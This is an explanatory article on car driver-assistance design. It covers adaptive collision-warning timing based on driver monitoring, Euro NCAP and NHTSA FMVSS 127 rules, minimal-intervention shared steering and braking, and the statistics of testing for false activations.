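The attentive driver will normally have braked before the car is 35 metres from the queue, so she hears no warning. The driver reading her phone gets 3.5 seconds to look up, understand and brake. This leaves little margin, because distracted drivers in simulators often took more than three seconds to brake for an unexpected event. If the system can't tell whether a driver is attentive, it uses a compromise timing, which may irritate her if she is attentive and come too late if she isn't.

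The threshold also changes during a single glance. SAVE-IT assumed a reaction time of 1.5 seconds when the driver first looked away and added a second for each further second she looked away, up to the maximum. If she looks down at her phone 4 seconds before impact, the warning comes about 0.6 seconds after she looks down, with 3.4 seconds left.

### What happened to the warnings on real roads

SAVE-IT tested this timing with 14 drivers in Indiana. Each drove about 120 miles, half of that distance with the adaptive system and half with the ordinary one. Forward collision warnings fell from 7.5 per 100 miles with the ordinary system to 2.2 with the adaptive one. Ten drivers preferred the adaptive system and three preferred the ordinary one. All 14 drivers worked for Delphi, which led the project, though not on related work.

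In a smaller trial in Michigan, the ordinary system would have given 71 warnings on drives with the adaptive system. The adaptive system held back 53 of these and added 5 others. The experimenters reviewed the 53 and judged none of them useful. But drivers showed no clear preference this time. Of eleven drivers, two chose each version and six wanted both available.

The reductions are probably larger than a car on sale would achieve. The researchers set the ordinary system to warn earlier than most cars of the time did, so that drivers would hear some warnings in a short trial. This gave the adaptive version more warnings to remove.

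The adaptive system also helped distracted drivers. On a test track, the car ahead braked while drivers were entering a destination. In the 27 cases where the driver hadn't looked up before the warning, drivers with the adaptive system braked an average of 0.9 seconds sooner.

### Why Volvo's researchers delay warnings instead of removing them

Ljung Aust and colleagues propose a much smaller adjustment. A driver looking at a screen needs about 0.5 to 0.7 seconds to look back at the road after a warning. If the warning comes at a time to collision (TTC) of 1.7 seconds, she sees the danger with 1.0 to 1.2 seconds left. An attentive driver sees it at 1.7 seconds, when it looks less serious, so she is more likely to think the warning unnecessary. Delaying the attentive driver's warning by 0.5 to 0.7 seconds lets both drivers judge the same situation with equal time to respond.

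At 72 km/h, a car travels 12 metres during a 0.6-second delay. At the same speed, SAVE-IT's two extremes are 60 metres apart, and the minimum difference Euro NCAP requires, 0.2 seconds, is equivalent to 4 metres.

Monitoring the driver also reduces guesswork about traffic. Designers usually add exceptions to a warning rule for situations such as overtaking, where time to collision (TTC) is short but the driver is probably in control. When they are unsure, they tend to leave the warning out. If the car can check where the driver is looking, it can warn inattentive drivers without relying on a list of exceptions.

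Like Källhammer and colleagues, however, the Volvo researchers don't want warnings to become too rare. At least half of customers learn how these systems work by trial and error, so drivers need to experience warnings in milder situations, where they can see the safety margin shrinking. SAVE-IT's rate of 2.2 warnings per 100 miles was high enough to keep them familiar, since an average American car would give almost 300 a year.

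One of the researchers' rules of thumb, that warnings must be right more than half the time or they will look random, is doubtful. When real dangers are rare, a warning that is right one time in ten can still be very informative. The rule may describe how warnings feel to drivers, but the researchers say the acceptable ratio still has to be measured.

### Euro NCAP's rule

Euro NCAP now lets car makers adjust both warnings and automatic braking to the driver's state, under the section "Links to Driver State" of its frontal-collision protocol (version 1.2, July 2026). For each test, the manufacturer predicts a result on a colour scale from green to red (worst). The standard range contains the basic tests, and the extended range varies the speeds and the point of impact.

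| Driver's state | Standard range, away from the extended range | Standard range, next to the extended range | Extended range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | As predicted, but the warning may come later | Any result except red | Any result, or no activation |
| Unknown | As predicted | As predicted | Any result except red |
| Distracted | As predicted or better | As predicted | As predicted |

The two standard-range columns apply to approaches to a stationary car or motorcycle, or to a slower car. The extended range also covers pedestrians, cyclists, and crossing and oncoming vehicles in many of the tests.

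To use the rule, a car must earn more than half of the points available for adjusting its forward systems to temporary distraction, and it must also adjust them for drowsiness and sleep. If driver monitoring fails, loses a function or is off, the collision systems must return to their nominal setting in less than one second.

A camera that followed only the head, like SAVE-IT's, could earn about 37% of the distraction points, too few to qualify. But phone use accounts for only about a quarter of those points, so a car could earn none for it and still qualify.

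The rule removes a commercial reason to warn every driver early. Laboratories test these cars with a distracted driver or a covered sensor, so a manufacturer can earn a good score without making the car equally sensitive for attentive drivers. This is a large concession in the extended range, where the car may withhold both the warning and the braking if it classifies the driver as attentive.

### Tuning a system to the warnings drivers accept

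Attention is only one reason drivers welcome some warnings and reject others. Källhammer and colleagues suggest finding out directly which warnings drivers accept and designing the system to match.

The twelve drivers flagged moments with a button, and the car also recorded hard braking and quick movements of the foot towards the brake, which gave 399 situations in all. After the drive, each driver watched a video of every situation, from 20 seconds before the trigger to 10 seconds after, and rated how acceptable a warning would have been, from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 100 (totally acceptable). The video also marked where the driver had been looking.

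Drivers accepted warnings most readily in situations where they had pressed the button, and least where they had only moved a foot quickly. They rated warnings about pedestrians higher than those about junctions, general traffic and unexpected events. Eight other people then rated 23 of the clips at a table, and their ratings varied across types of situation in a similar way (correlation 0.89). If further studies confirm this, designers could test warning strategies cheaply with video.

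Despite the correlation, the eight viewers' rankings of the clips agreed only weakly, with a coefficient of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. The viewers also rated the moments flagged by button lower than the original drivers did, perhaps because they didn't know the full context.

A more serious weakness is that all three triggers depend on the driver reacting. A driver who never noticed a cyclist didn't press the button or move her foot, so the cyclist is missing from the sample. The method can identify warnings that an aware driver would tolerate, but it needs other data on the hazards that drivers overlook.

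Supporters of this approach also argue that some false alarms are useful, because necessary alarms are too rare for drivers to learn to trust the system from them. This argument supports unnecessary activations rather than false ones, because drivers learn little from a warning they can't explain. Designers can use it to justify a few early warnings that drivers would find reasonable, but not to justify a poor sensor.

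### Looking at the road without seeing the danger

Four of the 15 crashes in the 100-Car Study don't fit the pattern of a driver looking away. A driver can face the road while thinking about something else, or look at a motorcycle without registering it. Partly for this reason, Ljung Aust and colleagues delay warnings for attentive drivers rather than suppress them.

Delaying the warning still leaves an attentive driver less time to react. If the system warns a distracted driver 2.75 seconds before the car reaches the queue, it warns an attentive one at 2.05 to 2.25 seconds. She then has 0.8 to 1.0 seconds before she must brake, which is enough if she is ready to act but probably not if she is thinking about something else. SAVE-IT's timing leaves her only 0.5 seconds, so the car would have to do most of the braking automatically.

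SAVE-IT gave up on detecting absent-mindedness because affordable cameras could not do it. In its experiments, mental distraction slowed drivers' reactions only a little when nothing hinted at the event beforehand, but considerably when there were clues, such as a vehicle cutting in front of the car ahead before that car braked. Euro NCAP's categories of temporary distraction still depend on where the driver looks, so a daydreaming driver who faces the road can count as attentive.

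Newer research tries to determine what the driver has looked at. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) notes that a general measure of gaze may not show whether a driver has paid attention to the vehicle she is about to hit. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) combines a camera facing the driver with one facing the road to identify the object she is looking at in each frame. This method could show that she has not looked at a cyclist, but not whether she has understood what the cyclist is about to do.

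*Considering Human Factors in Risk Maps for Robust and Foresighted Driver Warning* (Puphal, Hirano and colleagues, 2023) describes software that predicts what a driver will do given what she believes about the traffic, then checks whether that would be safe in the real traffic. In one simulation, a motorcyclist changed lanes without having noticed a car behind in the next lane. The software gave a warning about two seconds earlier than a system that assumed constant speeds. But the researchers gave the software the rider's mistake as an input, so the two-second gain depends on perfect knowledge of the rider, which no camera provides.

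### When the monitor is wrong

Sunglasses, a low cap, a long fringe or a hand at the top of the steering wheel can block the camera's view. Euro NCAP accepts that monitoring may fail in these cases, but requires the car to tell the driver within ten seconds. The return to the nominal setting deals with failures that the car detects.

It can't help when the monitor is wrong with high confidence. If SAVE-IT's system classified the phone reader as attentive, it would delay her warning by three seconds, and she would probably hit the queue unless the car braked. With the Volvo delay, the same mistake would delay the warning by about 0.6 seconds. A large adjustment removes more unnecessary warnings but needs a much more reliable monitor.

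Errors in judging what the driver needs may also affect how people drive. Reinmueller and Steinhauser (2019), in *Adaptive forward collision warnings*, studied an adaptive system that sometimes made such errors, and found that incorrect warnings were associated with undesirable changes in driving behaviour. A trial using a monitor that made no errors would not show this effect.

### Warnings about the driver

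The camera used to hold back collision warnings can also trigger new warnings when the driver is distracted. To earn full points from Euro NCAP, a car must give a visual signal and a sound or vibration when the driver looks away for too long at something unrelated to driving. *Car ADAS megatest* (Gibson, 2026), a comparison of seven popular cars in the British magazine Auto Express, reports that driver monitoring and speed warnings are making owners angry. In the same magazine, *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP has promised to improve the technology.

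SAVE-IT found a similar problem by 2008. Middle-aged drivers rated distraction alerts closer to useless than useful. The alerts reduced glances away from the road, but drivers braked no sooner, and sometimes slightly later. Reports shown after each drive worked better. By the fourth drive, drivers who received them braked sooner for a slowing car than those who didn't.

Euro NCAP lets a car suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver acknowledges the first, provided that the car also adjusts its safety systems to how attentive the driver is. When a driver checks a mirror, the car earns points only for making this adjustment silently, not for giving a warning.

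If a driver turns monitoring off to stop annoying distraction alerts, she may hear more collision warnings, because the collision system returns to its nominal setting and monitoring no longer holds any warnings back.

### Relying on the car to watch the road

Drivers who know the car will warn them earlier when they look away may look away more. *Adverse Behavioral Adaptation to Adaptive Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Reinmueller, Kiesel and Steinhauser, 2020) found signs of this in a simulator. With an adaptive system, drivers controlled their speed and distance less safely. When the system also gave them feedback, they spent more effort on a secondary task.

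Hiding the adjustment might reduce the temptation, but drivers in SAVE-IT's early road tests did not tolerate systems with complicated or hidden rules. A small adjustment seems better. The Volvo delay only makes up for the time a distracted driver needs to look up, so she gets no more time to respond than an attentive one. SAVE-IT's longest allowance gives her much more time, which helps in an emergency but also makes looking away seem safer. Nobody can tell from short simulator sessions how much drivers would exploit either version over several years.

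### Letting drivers choose early or late warnings

A simpler solution is to let drivers choose early, normal or late warnings from a menu. This needs no camera and accommodates differences in how people drive. In *Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system*, only the more aggressive drivers preferred timing fitted to their own reactions and found it less irritating.

But a fixed warning setting can't adjust to changes in a driver's attention. Someone who usually watches the road may reasonably choose late warnings, and will then get a late warning even when she is reading a message. Early warnings would protect her then but annoy her the rest of the time.

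Ljung Aust and colleagues doubt that tuning a system to each driver is worth the effort for a company that makes hundreds of thousands of cars. Their objection is about cost, and a menu with three settings costs little. Euro NCAP does not allow drivers to manually adjust how sensitively the car detects their state, or to cancel the extra sensitivity that this detection triggers.

The two methods can work together if the driver's choice applies only while she is watching the road. At 72 km/h, she might choose a warning between 1.75 and 2.75 seconds before she would reach the queue. If she picked up her phone, the car would ignore that choice and warn her early.

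## Correcting the driver's steering and braking as little as possible

Designers have to decide how much a system should intervene, as well as when. Emergency braking replaces the driver's command with its own, while a shared-control system combines its command with the driver's. Designers of shared-control systems usually aim for minimal intervention, changing the driver's steering and braking only as far as safety requires.

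### The smallest correction that keeps the car safe

Many times a second, the system chooses the command *u* that minimises

(*u* − *u*<sub>driver</sub>)², subject to the predicted path staying in *S*.

Here *u*<sub>driver</sub> is the driver's command, such as a steering angle, and *u* is the command the car carries out. The predicted path is where the car will go if it carries out *u*. The safe region *S* contains every combination of position, speed and direction from which at least one manoeuvre still avoids a crash. The car reaches the boundary of *S* when the last moments to brake and to steer have both passed.

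Suppose a crate has fallen onto the road. The driver steers 2 degrees to the left, but the car needs at least 3 degrees to clear it.

1. **Predict the driver.** The system reads her command and works out where the car will go if she keeps steering at 2 degrees.
2. **Compute the safe region.** It predicts where other road users will be and finds that the car stays safe at 3 degrees or more.
3. **Compare.** Her 2 degrees would take the car out of the safe region.
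4. **Correct.** Steering at 3 degrees gives a squared difference of 1, and steering at 4 degrees gives 4. The system chooses 3 and adds 1 degree.
5. **Release.** The loop starts again. Once she steers 3 degrees herself, or the crate is behind her, the smallest correction is zero.

Suppose the car could also pass the crate on the other side by steering at least 1 degree to the right. If the driver is steering 2 degrees left, passing on the right would take a correction of 3 degrees, compared with 1 degree for passing on the left, so the system helps her go left. If she were steering half a degree right, it would help her go right. The formula therefore tends to leave the choice of route to the driver. But at 1 degree left, both routes are 2 degrees away, and a slight movement of the wheel could switch which side the system chooses, so a practical system needs a rule for keeping to one route.

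If the system can also brake, the formula adds the squared corrections to steering and braking, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the car needs 1 degree of extra steering, 2 m/s² of extra braking, or a proportional mixture of the two. With equal weights, 0.8 degrees and 0.4 m/s² give the smallest total. That total is 0.8, compared with 1 for steering alone, because squaring makes larger corrections count disproportionately more.

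### Three ways of sharing control

An early approach, described by Anderson, Karumanchi and Iagnemma (2012) in *Constraint-based planning and control for safe, semi-autonomous operation of vehicles*, blended the driver's steering with that of an automatic planner, whose share grew with the threat predicted along the planned path. For example, if the driver steers 2 degrees to avoid a crate, the planner would steer 6 and the planner's share is 25%, the car steers 3 degrees (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6). With a share of 10%, it steers 2.4 degrees and hits the crate. Blending is smooth, but it protects the driver only if the planner's share rises fast enough.

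Anderson and colleagues also found, in *The intelligent copilot* (2013), that drivers approved of a surprisingly large amount of this kind of intervention as long as they could still do what they had set out to do. The researchers suggested that people don't perceive help as intervention unless it works against their goals.

Liu and colleagues proposed a similar method, in which the system takes over gradually. It models the driver and the system as two players in a game, and shifts weight from the driver's intended path to the system's.

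*Semiautonomous vehicular control using driver modeling* (Shia, Vasudevan, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2014) adds a model that predicts how the driver will steer. The system then chooses the safe steering angle closest to that prediction. If the predicted steering is already safe, it makes no correction, so the model in effect determines whether the system intervenes. When the model predicts that the driver is about to make a safe turn, the system holds off, even if the prediction is wrong and she does not turn.

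The third approach, parallel autonomy, does not use a driver model. *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that plans about nine seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. It assumes that the driver wants to keep her present steering and acceleration, but the weight on this assumption falls to a tenth within half a second. Further ahead, the plan mostly follows the lane, makes progress and avoids jerky movements. The system counts a plan as safe if the probability of a collision stays below a set limit, so even minimal intervention depends on a threshold.

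Schwarting and colleagues tested the system in 50 random simulations of a left turn across traffic followed by a merge, giving it commands that would otherwise have caused crashes. No collisions occurred, although with only 50 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 6%. When an aggressive driver accelerated towards crossing traffic, the system stopped the car and let it go once there was a gap. With a calm driver it changed very little, and it let her wait at the junction longer than she needed to.

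In the team's later simulations, the correction averaged 23% of the largest possible one for an aggressive driver and 3% for a calm one. The software had the position of every other vehicle, which a real car does not. The team also converted a 2015 Toyota Prius V into a test car, which Naser, Dorhout and colleagues describe.

### Small early corrections or one late override

A system can leave the driver free until the car reaches the edge of the safe region, and then take over. This design is the least restrictive if restriction is measured by the share of time the system acts. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared this design with a version of the minimal-intervention formula. Both are safety filters, which check each command before the car carries it out and change it if it is unsafe.

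Both filters used the same estimate of safety, *V*, which is roughly the smallest distance the car will have from the edge of the track or the other car if someone drives it as well as possible from now on. The late filter waited until *V* reached zero and then ignored the driver. At each step, the gentle filter chose the command closest to the driver's that left at least 70% of *V*. If *V* was 1 metre, the next command had to leave at least 0.7 metres. The gentle filter therefore acted sooner when the driver was reducing *V* quickly.

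Eighty-three people drove a simulated racing car at Silverstone for five minutes without help, ten minutes with or without a filter, and another five minutes without help. The gentle filter was active for 30.3% of the assisted session and the late filter for 19.7%. The average change to the driver's steering, throttle and brake was 0.184 with the gentle filter and 0.305 with the late one, on a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1.

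If those averages include the moments without a correction, the gentle filter changed the driver's commands about 40% less overall. If they cover only the corrections, both filters changed the commands by nearly the same total, and the gentle one did so through more, smaller corrections. Either way, drivers preferred the gentle filter, which acted more often. Drivers with the gentle filter felt more in control and found the drive smoother than those with the late filter, and they were more satisfied than those with the late filter or no help. Their sense of control was not significantly lower than that of drivers without help.

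This is some evidence against the advice that a system should act as rarely as possible, since drivers preferred the filter that activated more often. But these drivers were racing, so they spent far more time near the limit than ordinary drivers do, and arrows on the screen explained every correction. A driver on a quiet road might well object to a car that adjusted her steering 30% of the time.

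With the gentle filter, failures stayed close to zero and drivers left the track significantly less often than without help. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. The gentle filter searched for the smallest correction only between the driver's command and that of an automatic fallback driver, because relying on the learned estimate alone had given poor safety. A smaller safe correction may therefore sometimes have existed outside that range.

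In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a simulator study at Delft, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) looked at the opposite situation, in which the driver has to correct the system. They had 24 people overtake traffic at a fixed 50 km/h. In every assisted drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation stopped steering when the driver pushed the wheel with more than a light force, and gradually resumed after the driver had stopped pushing for a second.

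Drivers reacted 1.3 standard deviations sooner when they shared the wheel. Their strongest push was also weaker, and they had more time to spare before a collision. The difference in reaction time is less certain than it looks, because George and colleagues used a different signal in each mode to detect the driver's response. Still, the results support keeping the driver's hands involved in steering if the automation may fail without warning.

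### Nudges and brake pulses as warnings

A small intervention can also tell the driver that something is wrong. Robinson, Lerner and colleagues tested this for the US government in a large moving simulator (*Crash Warning Interface Metrics*, 2011). Ninety drivers had to turn round and trace a simulated insect on a screen behind them while the car drifted out of its lane. Each group of 18 drivers received either no warning, a sound, a vibrating steering wheel, a weak steering correction or a strong one.

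All four kinds of help were better than none, and the weak correction often did best. Drivers who had it strayed less far over the line and made fewer inappropriate responses than most of the other groups. The strong correction was best at keeping the car from completely leaving its lane. Part of the benefit must have come from the car's own steering, so the results don't show how well a correction works purely as a warning.

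The system also activated falsely in a construction zone, when the car was not leaving its lane. Drivers with the strong correction steered earlier and more abruptly than the others, and the car moved more violently. This is direct evidence that drivers may react badly when a car steers for no reason, and that the strength of the steering affects how they react.

The steering correction did best on lane departures, but drivers who had the sound or the vibration considered their system more helpful, more reliable and easier to interpret than drivers whose car had steered. The sound was rated best.

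In a second experiment, 48 distracted drivers approached a stopped or slowing car and received a brief pulse of braking, a sound and projected symbol, or no warning. Drivers who felt the pulse pressed the brake less hard, and their peak deceleration was 15% lower than in the other groups. They may have left some of the braking to the car. The number of drivers who avoided a collision did not differ between the groups. Drivers found the sound and symbol easier to interpret than the pulse.

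A third test warned drivers with a tug on the seat belt, which gets the driver's attention without moving the car. The warning came 2.1 seconds before the car would reach an inflatable vehicle. All eight drivers without a warning hit it, as did seven of the eight who heard only a beep. About half of those who felt the belt tighten avoided it. A false alarm from the belt can still startle the driver, but it can't push the car out of its lane or surprise the driver behind.

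### Minutes of driving, not weeks

None of these experiments measured acceptance over weeks of driving. Oh and colleagues gave each person ten minutes with a filter, the assisted drives at Delft took about 15 minutes in total, and Robinson and colleagues' lane departure drive lasted about 30 minutes. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) tests whether a system that learns from drivers' reactions needs fewer corrections, using 43 people and a track that takes three and a half minutes to drive.

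The participants are also unusual. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which uses shared steering to teach racing, they were 23 on average, and 32 of the 48 had taken part in shared-control tests before. Such people may be more patient with steering corrections than drivers who feel them on every commute.

Long exposure to corrections could also change how people drive. The racing drivers who had used either filter became slower when they drove without it, while those who had practised without a filter kept improving. These differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that drivers may rely on corrections instead of learning from them.

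### Lane keeping in ordinary cars

Most drivers who have felt a car correct their steering have felt lane keeping assistance do it. Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) distinguishes this from emergency lane keeping and lane centring. Emergency lane keeping, which is on by default, steers the car back when it is about to cross a solid line or the edge of the road, or drift into oncoming or overtaking traffic. Lane centring influences the steering continuously to help keep the car in its lane.

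Lane keeping assistance and emergency lane keeping resemble the minimal-intervention formula, with the lane as the safe region. They leave the driver alone until the car is close to the line. Oh and colleagues describe how the car can then bounce from one lane marking to the other, and how some drivers lose confidence and switch the system off, even though it reduces lane departures. A system that stops steering as soon as the car is safe may leave the car pointing slightly towards the opposite line. Steering until the car is parallel to the lane could avoid this, but that is a larger correction than the formula requires.

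Lane centring doesn't make the car bounce in this way, but it steers against the driver more often. She may want to keep left on a narrow road because of oncoming lorries, or move over for a cyclist without leaving her lane.

### How the driver overrules the system

The formula on its own gives the driver no way to overrule the system. However hard she steers, the result stays in the safe region, which is dangerous if the software has mistaken a shadow for a wall. Cars on sale therefore let the driver cancel emergency braking with the accelerator, and usually let her overcome lane keeping by turning the wheel more firmly.

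Euro NCAP measures how much effort a driver needs to steer against lane centring. The car drives at 72 km/h in a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the laboratory steers it towards the edge of the lane without indicating, as if to avoid a pothole. It then repeats the test with a larger movement, taking the car half a metre over the line. The car earns full points for steering effort if both manoeuvres take no more than 2.5 newton metres. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is about 13 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a 1.3-kilogram bag. A car that needs more effort can still earn full points if the assistance adds no more than a third to the normal effort, but it earns none if the assistance doubles it.

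Euro NCAP gives four times as many points for what the assistance does during and after the manoeuvre, if the driver can override it with less than 5 newton metres of torque.

| Driver's manoeuvre | Required response |
|---|---|
| Avoids a pothole within the lane | Keep assisting throughout |
| Moves partly into the next lane and returns | May stop assisting, but must resume by itself |
| Changes lane completely | Stop assisting, then resume in the new lane |

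These rules discourage systems that switch off at the driver's first touch, which would leave the driver without help just after dodging a pothole. At Delft, the automation disengaged at only 0.2 newton metres of torque. It was easy to override, but several drivers said they had to readjust after abrupt changes of control. If the limit is very high, however, a driver with weak arms may be unable to correct a false activation.

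### Where shared control goes wrong

If the driver and the system steer in different directions, they can end up pushing against each other through the wheel. George and colleagues measured this opposing force and found that the stronger it was, the less drivers felt that the car had understood their intentions. The automation followed a prerecorded path and could not adapt to the driver, so drivers felt understood when the path happened to suit them. The simulations of parallel autonomy could not reveal this kind of conflict because the simulator's controls lacked realistic feedback.

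Cautious predictions can cause constant small corrections. A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. If the system keeps a half-metre margin, it starts to steer when the car is more than 0.35 metres from the centre, and the driver might feel a correction on every bend. Schwarting and colleagues found a related effect in traffic. When their system allowed for uncertainty about where other vehicles would go, it ruled out a merge that it otherwise permitted. Extra caution shrinks the region the system treats as safe, so even the smallest correction that keeps the car inside it is larger than the real danger requires.

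A small correction can come too late. To move half a metre sideways in 2 seconds, a car needs a sideways acceleration of 0.25 m/s², which the driver may barely notice. With half a second left, it needs 4 m/s², sixteen times as much. If the system applied only 0.25 m/s², the car would move about 3 centimetres in that time. A designer who limits the strength of the steering to avoid startling the driver therefore has to let the system start steering earlier.

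## Testing that a system stays quiet when there is no danger

A car maker can show that a car brakes for a real obstacle in a few days of testing, using a track and a dummy. Showing that the car almost never brakes without a reason takes far longer, because it has to be driven a long distance without braking needlessly.

### How far a car must drive without a wrong activation

Suppose a test car drives *N* kilometres without a wrong activation. Its true rate may be very low, or it may have been lucky. If wrong activations occur independently of each other at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, the probability of none in *N* kilometres is e<sup>−*rN*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a lucky drive would have only a 5% chance:

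e<sup>−*rN*</sup> = 0.05, so *r* = 2.996/*N*, or about 3/*N*.

To show with 95% confidence that a system activates wrongly less than once per 100,000 km, a tester needs 300,000 km of driving without a wrong activation. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At an average of 50 km/h, the test takes 6,000 hours, or 25 days for thirty cars driving eight hours a day. A system that activates wrongly once per 100,000 km on average has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 km without a wrong activation, so a test of that length is too short.

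Requiring zero wrong activations also fails many good cars. A car that activates wrongly once per 300,000 km is three times better than the target, but it has a 63% chance of at least one wrong activation during the test. A tester can instead plan a longer drive that allows for a few wrong activations.

| Wrong activations allowed | Distance needed to show fewer than one per 100,000 km |
|---|---|
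| 0 | 300,000 km |
| 1 | 474,000 km |
| 2 | 630,000 km |
| 5 | 1,051,000 km |

The tester has to choose the row before starting, because extending the drive each time the car fails gives a bad system several chances to pass.

Stricter targets quickly become impractical to verify with test cars. The limit derived earlier from human rear-end crashes was about one unintended braking in 3.5 million km. To show that they meet it, the thirty cars would have to drive 10.5 million km without an unintended braking, which would take almost two and a half years. By then the maker would probably have changed the software, and kilometres driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

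The type of road used in a test matters as much as the distance driven. The simplified system that Betschinske and Peters ran on recorded traffic did not brake in almost 36,000 km of motorway driving, so by the rule of three its rate of wrong braking there was below one per 12,000 km. But at intersections it braked often, and mostly without need. A maker could therefore report a low rate of wrong braking for that system by testing it mainly on motorways.

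Repeating a route has a similar drawback. A car that drives a 1,000 km loop 300 times covers the required distance but passes only one loop's worth of bridges, signs and bends. If none of them confuses the sensors on the first lap, the other 299 laps add little evidence about bridges elsewhere.

### Track, replay, road and fleet

Car makers and regulators have four main ways to look for wrong activations.

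| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Track test | Whether the finished car brakes in a particular harmless scene | It covers few scenes and gives no rate per kilometre |
| Replay of recorded drives | How often a new software version would have acted on the same drives | The recording can't show what the driver would have done after the activation |
| Road drive | How often the finished car acts in mixed traffic, and how it feels | It is usually too short to measure rare events |
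| Fleet data | How often cars act over millions of kilometres | Someone has to judge from limited data whether there was a danger |

Track tests are better at exposing a bad system than at confirming a good one. A car that brakes for a steel plate about one time in four could still drive over it ten times in a row without braking. But three runs without a threat were enough to reveal a serious problem in Akula and colleagues' golf cart, which braked in all of them. A cart that braked in only a third of such runs would do that less than 4% of the time.

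Replaying recorded drives is the cheapest way to compare two versions of the software, and it gives both exactly the same traffic. It works well until the system activates. After that, the real car would have slowed down, so the recording no longer matches. Engineers may also be tempted to adjust the software until it makes no mistakes on the recordings. The rule of three then no longer applies, because they have fitted the system to the test, and they need new recordings to find out how well it performs.

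Many teams fill their test sets with difficult scenes, as Li Auto did with its 6,000 harmless but misleading ones. This finds errors much faster than ordinary driving does. But to turn the result into a rate per kilometre, the team has to know how often a driver meets each kind of scene.

A maker can combine road and fleet testing by running the system in many cars without letting it brake, and recording when it would have braked. Li Auto covered 10 million km this way. The method protects drivers from an unproven system, but it can't show how they would react to the braking. Reviewers also have to decide which activations were wrong, and they don't always agree.

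### What the US standard requires

The American regulator, NHTSA, chose track tests. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) created FMVSS No. 127, which the agency estimated would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 non-fatal injuries a year. Earlier programmes had tested cars at up to 40 km/h, but most deaths and injuries happen in faster crashes.

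Under the text in the eCFR, AEB must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h when the danger is a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h when it is a pedestrian. The track tests cover a narrower range. In the tests with a vehicle ahead, the car must warn the driver and then avoid any contact in these situations:

- The other vehicle is stationary. The test car approaches at 10 to 80 km/h with no braking by the driver, or at 70 to 100 km/h with a brake application one second after the warning.
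- The other vehicle is moving at 20 km/h. The test car approaches at 40 to 80 km/h without help, or at 70 to 100 km/h with it.
- Both vehicles are travelling at 50 or 80 km/h, between 12 and 40 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g.

The pedestrian tests also require the car to avoid contact, and some of them take place in the dark.

*FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists only two tests for false activation. In one, a steel trench plate measuring 2.4 by 3.7 metres lies in the car's path. In the other, the car passes between two vehicles that stand outside its path, and the system has to recognise that the gap between them is clear. The car drives at 80 km/h in both tests.

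The car passes if it adds less than 0.25 g of braking, so it can pass without staying quiet. Braking at just under that limit for one second would slow the car by almost 9 km/h, which the driver would certainly notice.

The test conditions also remove many ordinary causes of wrong activations. According to the eCFR, the track must be dry, with no bridge, sign or gantry overhead. Nothing may be within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path unless the test calls for it. The tester may not drive towards a low sun or in rain or fog, and the sensors must be clean. These rules make results repeatable, but they exclude the parked cars, guardrails and reflections that cause errors on real roads.

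NHTSA was not more worried about false activations, mainly because it did not expect them from "well-designed systems". It considered two alternatives to the track tests, requiring manufacturers to document how they had designed the system or requiring cars to store data about activations, but it kept the tests. Either alternative could have provided evidence about how often the car brakes wrongly over a long distance, which two scenes on a track cannot provide.

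Car makers have other reasons to avoid wrong activations. Customers complain about them, and NHTSA can seek a recall if a car's braking is dangerous. But the tests mainly give makers an incentive to have their cars brake more readily. NHTSA may choose any speed in the permitted range and repeat a test as often as it likes, and the car must avoid contact every time. A car that succeeds in 99% of runs has only a 61% chance of passing 50 in a row. Car makers asked for a rule that would let a car pass with, for example, five successes in seven runs, but the agency refused.

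The tests with a real threat do not penalize braking too early. In response to the car makers' petitions, NHTSA (2024) removed the word "imminent" from the performance test for vehicles ahead, to make clear that the timing of the braking is not part of the test. Under a separate requirement, AEB must still brake when a collision is imminent, but the agency declined to define "imminent".

### The dispute over avoiding all contact

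Car makers argue that to avoid every collision at high speed, a system must brake before it can be sure of the danger. Physics supports this to some extent, because at 80 km/h a car has to start braking about half a second before the driver's last chance to swerve.

According to NHTSA, Honda and Nissan objected that the tests in the original proposal ignored the possibility of steering around the obstacle. Honda added that its current systems would have to brake with much less certainty about what they had detected, and would need a complete redesign. Bosch, which supplies sensors and brakes, reported that in its tests at about 75 km/h, it had trouble getting several sensors to confirm an object reliably in time to avoid it.

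The companies suggested several ways to relax the requirement, which would have very different effects. Mitsubishi wanted to allow a gentle impact, for example at 10 km/h, and the car makers later petitioned for the same figure. MEMA, a suppliers' association, proposed requiring cars to avoid contact only up to about 40 km/h and to slow down by a realistic amount above that.

Allowing an impact at 10 km/h would do little to prevent premature braking. A car that brakes from 80 km/h at 8 m/s² could start braking only about 0.02 seconds later, because it loses the last 10 km/h in less than half a metre. The United Nations rule permits a much harder impact when the car is initially travelling at 60 km/h, so a system can wait until the driver can no longer swerve. Only a concession that large, like MEMA's, would answer the objection about steering.

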